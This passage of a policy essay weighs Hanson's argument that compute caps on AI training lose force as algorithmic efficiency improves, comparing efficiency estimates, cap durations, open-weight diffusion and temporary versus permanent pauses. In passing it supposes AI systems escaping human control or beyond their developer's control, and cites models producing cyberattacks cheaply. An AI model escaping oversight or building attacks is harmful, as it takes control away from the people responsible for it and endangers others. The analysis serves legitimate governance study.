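Hanson also thinks "pause" is a misleading name for such rules. Nobody seems close to a dramatic improvement in controlling AI, so regulators who waited until they stopped worrying might keep the rules for a very long time. He adds that agencies often expand even when public opinion and technology stay the same, and that AI rules would soon need something like a world government to enforce them. He presents this as a risk, and accepts that a serious enough danger could justify regulation even if it is unreliable.

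The history of regulation only partly supports his claim about agencies. American chip controls have spread since 2022 from a few processors to memory and rented computing power. But the government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as fears faded. The argument from falling costs is stronger because it would apply even to regulators who didn't want to widen their rules. But it assumes that they are trying to control a fixed level of capability, however many people can reach it.

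### Cheaper answers and cheaper training

Hanson's tenfold figure is about the cost of using AI, not the cost of training it. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which raises the cost of training but lowers the price of each answer. Prices also fall when competition forces sellers to accept smaller profits.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that separates some of these causes. It tracks the price of running open-weight models that can reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Cheaper hardware cuts that price by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and better methods cut it by a factor of about 3.2 (90% interval 1.5 to 6.75). Together they cut it by a factor of about four a year, which is well below Hanson's central figure but within his range.

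The price of answers is the right measure for someone who buys or rents AI, but a cap on training depends on how much computation a developer needs to make the model.

### Three estimates of how fast training improves

Researchers usually measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much the compute needed to reach the same level of performance falls each year. Recent estimates range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60.

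The threefold estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights, its training data and its date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, not the later rounds of training that have recently improved models a lot.

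Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated sixfold. They combined 38 tests into a single capability score *C* and related it to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* · log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the estimate of *k* is based on only twelve of Meta's Llama models, in three families. Separately, the families give factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the uncertainty ranges from 1 to 50.

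The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft agreement. For each of several capability levels, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a trend line to them. The compute needed falls sixteenfold a year on the median line and nearly sixtyfold on a weighted average, but the individual lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess is twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

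His method has obvious weaknesses. One line starts with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched with far less compute about a week later, too soon for AI methods to have improved that much. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers trained them for the tests. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable for such reasons. But the critic still expected a fall of nearly thirteenfold on the same measure over the next year, so the two disagreed less than it first seemed.

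Scher measured *catch-up*, or how cheaply a developer can reproduce what another has already done. This measure includes the help developers get from existing models, which makes catch-up faster than frontier progress. Catch-up is probably the better measure for Hanson's argument, which is about others gaining a capability that already exists.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the threefold estimate, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The author concedes that his earlier study wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, an assumption that might have made progress look much faster than it was.

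### How long a fixed cap would last

Suppose a government caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's draft would. A result that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, the estimate for Grok 4, is 500 times over the cap. If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, the result will fit under the cap after

log 500 ÷ log *g* years.

The last column of the table shows how long it would be before a single RTX 4090 gaming card could match the same result by running for a year. The card can do about 2 × 10²¹ operations in a year.

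| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until one gaming card could do it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The gaming-card figures don't account for the card's small memory, which would make such a run awkward or impossible. On the other hand, they also don't account for people buying better cards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year over the long run. Cheaper chips let more people afford to train a model up to a cap measured in operations, but they don't help a model fit under that cap.

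The change in cost shows why Hanson expects so many newcomers. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s costs about $690 million, which only a very rich company can afford. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, which many universities and medium-sized firms could afford. Older kinds of AI have already become much cheaper to train. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

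Still, Grok 4 is already on sale, so a small company being able to reproduce it in 2030 would be no disaster. The danger depends on how far above the cap the feared capability lies. If it would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, it would fit under the cap after nearly ten years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or a little over two and a half years if it improved sixtyfold a year. Nobody knows how much compute the capability would take, and a government that guesses wrong may find out only after someone has achieved it.

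### Whether a cap would slow the gains

All these rates come from years when developers were also training ever larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give some reason to think that the efficiency gains and the growth in model size are connected. The earlier threefold estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, the researchers removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested account for less than a factor of 10, and they estimate that those they didn't test account for less than another factor of 10, so the total gain at small scale is less than 100-fold.

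Much of the remaining gain seems to come from changes that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. In their experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. A better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training data also helped more in large runs. They estimate that these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains they could explain at 2023 levels of compute.

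A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, today's 5 × 10²⁶ result would take about fifteen years to fit under a cap of 10²⁴. That estimate is very uncertain, because a run at the cap would be at least a million times larger than any in these experiments. Epoch AI also notes that the researchers extrapolated their results by five orders of magnitude to reach their main conclusion.

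Other work supports this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab, who found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that performance at the frontier is mostly explained by compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold for the top models it studied. It also finds that the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold, or 8,000-fold with small developers included. A cap might therefore slow new capabilities much more than it slows copies of old ones that need little compute.

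Some progress would continue under a cap on training. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers can clean up text or write new practice problems without a large training run. Engineers who can't train a bigger model also have more reason to improve a small one, as DeepSeek's engineers did when chips were scarce. And a cap wouldn't stop companies from using existing models to help with research. If a cap cut the yearly gain from tenfold to threefold, a 500-fold improvement would take 5.7 years instead of 2.7. That delay would be useful, but the cap would eventually lose its effect.

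### Capability that spreads without a large training run

The quickest way around a cap is to download a finished model rather than train one more efficiently. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of MIRI, not to be confused with Mechanize co-founder Matthew Barnett, points out that a model which takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models come to about a terabyte, which thirteen H100s can hold. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100s undeclared, so people would still be free to run today's best open models in an office.

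That is deliberate, since its supporters don't consider today's models catastrophically dangerous. If a dangerous model were released, governments would have to watch clusters of this size or smaller. Keeping it secret would only partly help. Peter Barnett argues that once rivals know the model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone. Similarly, carneross compares AI to biological weapons because both are easy to hide. The comparison suits a finished model much better than a training run with 100,000 chips.

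Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated their average lag at about three months. ChinaTalk's more recent estimate is six or seven months for Chinese developers, whose leading models are mostly open-weight. These comparisons rely on test scores, which may understate the gap. In August 2025 Epoch AI also found that the best models small enough to run on a single gaming card matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. A card with 24 gigabytes can hold at most about 48 billion weights, even at half a byte each, so these are much smaller models that have caught up with older, larger ones, not compressed copies of frontier models.

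Distillation explains some of this. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. A developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore get closer to a much larger model's abilities than its own training run would suggest. But the developer needs access to the larger model to distill it. If no one may train a better model to distill from, distillation can spread existing abilities but will have trouble going much beyond them.

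Developers can also get more from a model by letting it work longer on each problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such methods improve capabilities after training has finished. The imaginary model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token, so a million tokens of reasoning would take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or a little over eight minutes of arithmetic on one H100. A thousand attempts of that length would take the same chip about six days. None of this computation counts towards a limit on training. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute, which is about two years' progress at a threefold yearly gain.

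Inference runs on physical chips, so if a dangerous task needs thousands of them for weeks, a government can look for them in the same data centres where it looks for training. But many tasks need far less computing power. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, a price that would deter hardly anyone who wanted to do serious harm.

### Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds

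In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She therefore considered thresholds as governments had written them shortsighted and likely to fail. Small models had repeatedly outperformed much larger ones. Better data, later training and extra computation when a model was used all improved performance in ways that a count of training operations largely left out. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a given scale. She recommended adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

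Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, but think it is the best available way to decide which general-purpose models deserve a closer look, because developers can estimate it early and outsiders can check it. A regulator can then test the model itself before deciding what the developer must do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also supports using compute thresholds to trigger scrutiny, but argues that compute is too poor a measure to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

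Hooker's objection is therefore stronger against a ban than against European and Californian law, which use thresholds mainly to decide who has to report and test. MIRI's draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever the model can do. That may be defensible if waiting until a model can be tested is too dangerous, but it would forbid many harmless models and, as methods improve, permit some harmful ones.

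### Rules that follow the frontier

Legislators could avoid Hanson's conclusion by regulating only the most capable models of the day and exempting older ones as better ones appear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A threshold that rose at the same pace would go from 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three years, and would probably still cover only a handful of developers. If legislators left it at 10²⁶, it would gradually cover more companies because they were spending more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise such limits.

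Pilz and colleagues explain why supervising the companies that spend the most might be enough for some purposes. As efficiency improves, more people can reach a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and everyone can get more performance from the same budget (the *performance effect*). The companies that spend the most therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. A government that supervises those companies can have them test for new dangers, report what they find and strengthen their security before others catch up.

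Hanson grants that this reply could make sense if only the most powerful systems might escape human control and those systems could restrain weaker ones. But he objects that rules strict enough to hold back the frontier would let everyone else reach it. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, the leaders would lose the performance effect while the access effect continued. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year and computing power per dollar grows 50% a year. A firm with a hundredth of the leaders' budget could then match a stationary frontier in about three years. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it would take about 20 months.

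This is a good objection to a standstill. It is much weaker against rules that only require tests and reports, since those let the frontier keep moving. Under a modest slowdown, which falls between the two, the number of regulated firms would rise somewhat. But rules that follow the frontier can't stop a given capability from spreading. If a 2027 model would let a small group start a pandemic, it will still let them do so in 2030, when it is no longer at the frontier and the rules no longer cover it.

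### Lowering the cap each year

A government that does want to keep a fixed capability out of reach has to lower its compute cap as methods improve, and here Hanson's arithmetic is hard to dispute. If methods improve threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. Sixteen undeclared H100s could do a run that size in a little over two months. If methods improve tenfold a year, the cap would have to fall to 10²¹ over the same period, which a single H100 could reach in a month. Even at the threefold rate, after ten years a gaming card could reach the cap in about three days.

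At that point, defining AI also becomes a problem again. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP affects so few computers that officials can ask each owner what the machine is doing. But a cap low enough for one gaming card to reach in three days could also cover games, film effects and scientific simulations, unless inspectors looked at the programs to see which were training AI. To do that, they would need access to ordinary people's computers and a legal definition of AI precise enough to apply to the programs they found.

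Peter Barnett accepts much of this. He writes that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Like MIRI's draft, he proposes restricting research too, and he thinks some such restriction would be needed to hold back AI for more than a few months. Restricting research could considerably slow the fall in the compute needed, but not stop it. Even if that amount fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, after ten years the cap would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could reach in a month. And if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviewing human scientists will be much less useful.

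A falling cap can therefore help a government keep a dangerous capability from everyone for some years, though the burden grows the longer the cap lasts. To make the cap permanent, the government would have to either nearly stop progress in methods or impose the kind of general surveillance that Hanson fears. He is right about a permanent cap, though the surveillance might begin with researchers before it reached people's laptops.

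### Duties on deployment and time for defences

Governments could instead leave training mostly alone and regulate how people use the models, as they already do with credit scores and medical software. Hanson himself says society usually handles harm through legal liability where law is available, and that seems right for ordinary harms.

Such rules would cover more people as AI got cheaper, just as traffic law covered more people as cars got cheaper. But officials wouldn't have to inspect everyone, because punishing the worst offenders is enough when each violation does limited harm. It wouldn't be enough for a model whose first misuse could be a catastrophe. A government would have to monitor small computing clusters to control how such a model is used, which Peter Barnett considers far harder than preventing its training.

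Delay can also give people time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the companies that first find a dangerous capability could use it defensively before it spreads. A model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, could help repair widely used programs before criminals had anything as good. Governments could give selected defenders early access and pay for the repairs. Once people had installed the repairs, the capability would be less dangerous in everyone's hands, and the government wouldn't need to suppress it forever.

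This works better the longer the interval is. If a developer keeps its weights secret, followers with much less money may need two or three years. If another laboratory publishes comparable weights after three to seven months, defenders have only that long, so rules on publishing the most dangerous models may matter more here than a cap on training. The approach also suits some dangers better than others. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. A new vaccine also takes much longer to reach millions of people than a software patch takes to reach millions of machines, which can happen overnight. The approach also wouldn't help much against an AI that its own developer can't control.

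Hanson adds that people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them, so preventing powerful AI would also prevent much of the learning about how to control it. This is a serious objection to a long ban but a weaker one to a short slowdown, during which researchers could study the models they already have, many of which they don't yet understand well.

### A temporary slowdown compared with a permanent ban

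The length of a limit changes how much control it needs. To stay effective for *T* years without tightening, a cap has to start below the dangerous level by a factor of *g*ᵀ, where *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency:

| Yearly gain | Six months | One year | Ten years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 billion |
| 60 | 7.7 | 60 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

For a six-month slowdown, a government could set the cap ten times lower than it otherwise would and be safe even at the fastest of these rates, provided it had judged the dangerous level correctly. It would need to watch the largest clusters and get rival governments to do the same, but it wouldn't have to interview researchers or register gaming computers. For a ten-year ban, no practical starting cap is low enough, except perhaps at the slowest rate, so the authorities would have to restrict research, keep extending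 the rules to smaller clusters, or both.

Methods that researchers discover during even a short slowdown remain available after it ends, so a second slowdown two years later would have to start from a lower cap than the first. The second might still be easier to enforce, because governments would have had time to record where new chips went.

A short limit could also become a long one. Matthew Barnett, the Mechanize co-founder, warned in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* of a considerable chance that society would, in practice, impose an indefinite ban. Hanson makes much the same point about regulators who never stop worrying. Legislators could reduce that risk by writing an expiry date into the law and requiring a new vote to extend it, though a later legislature that was frightened enough could keep extending it.
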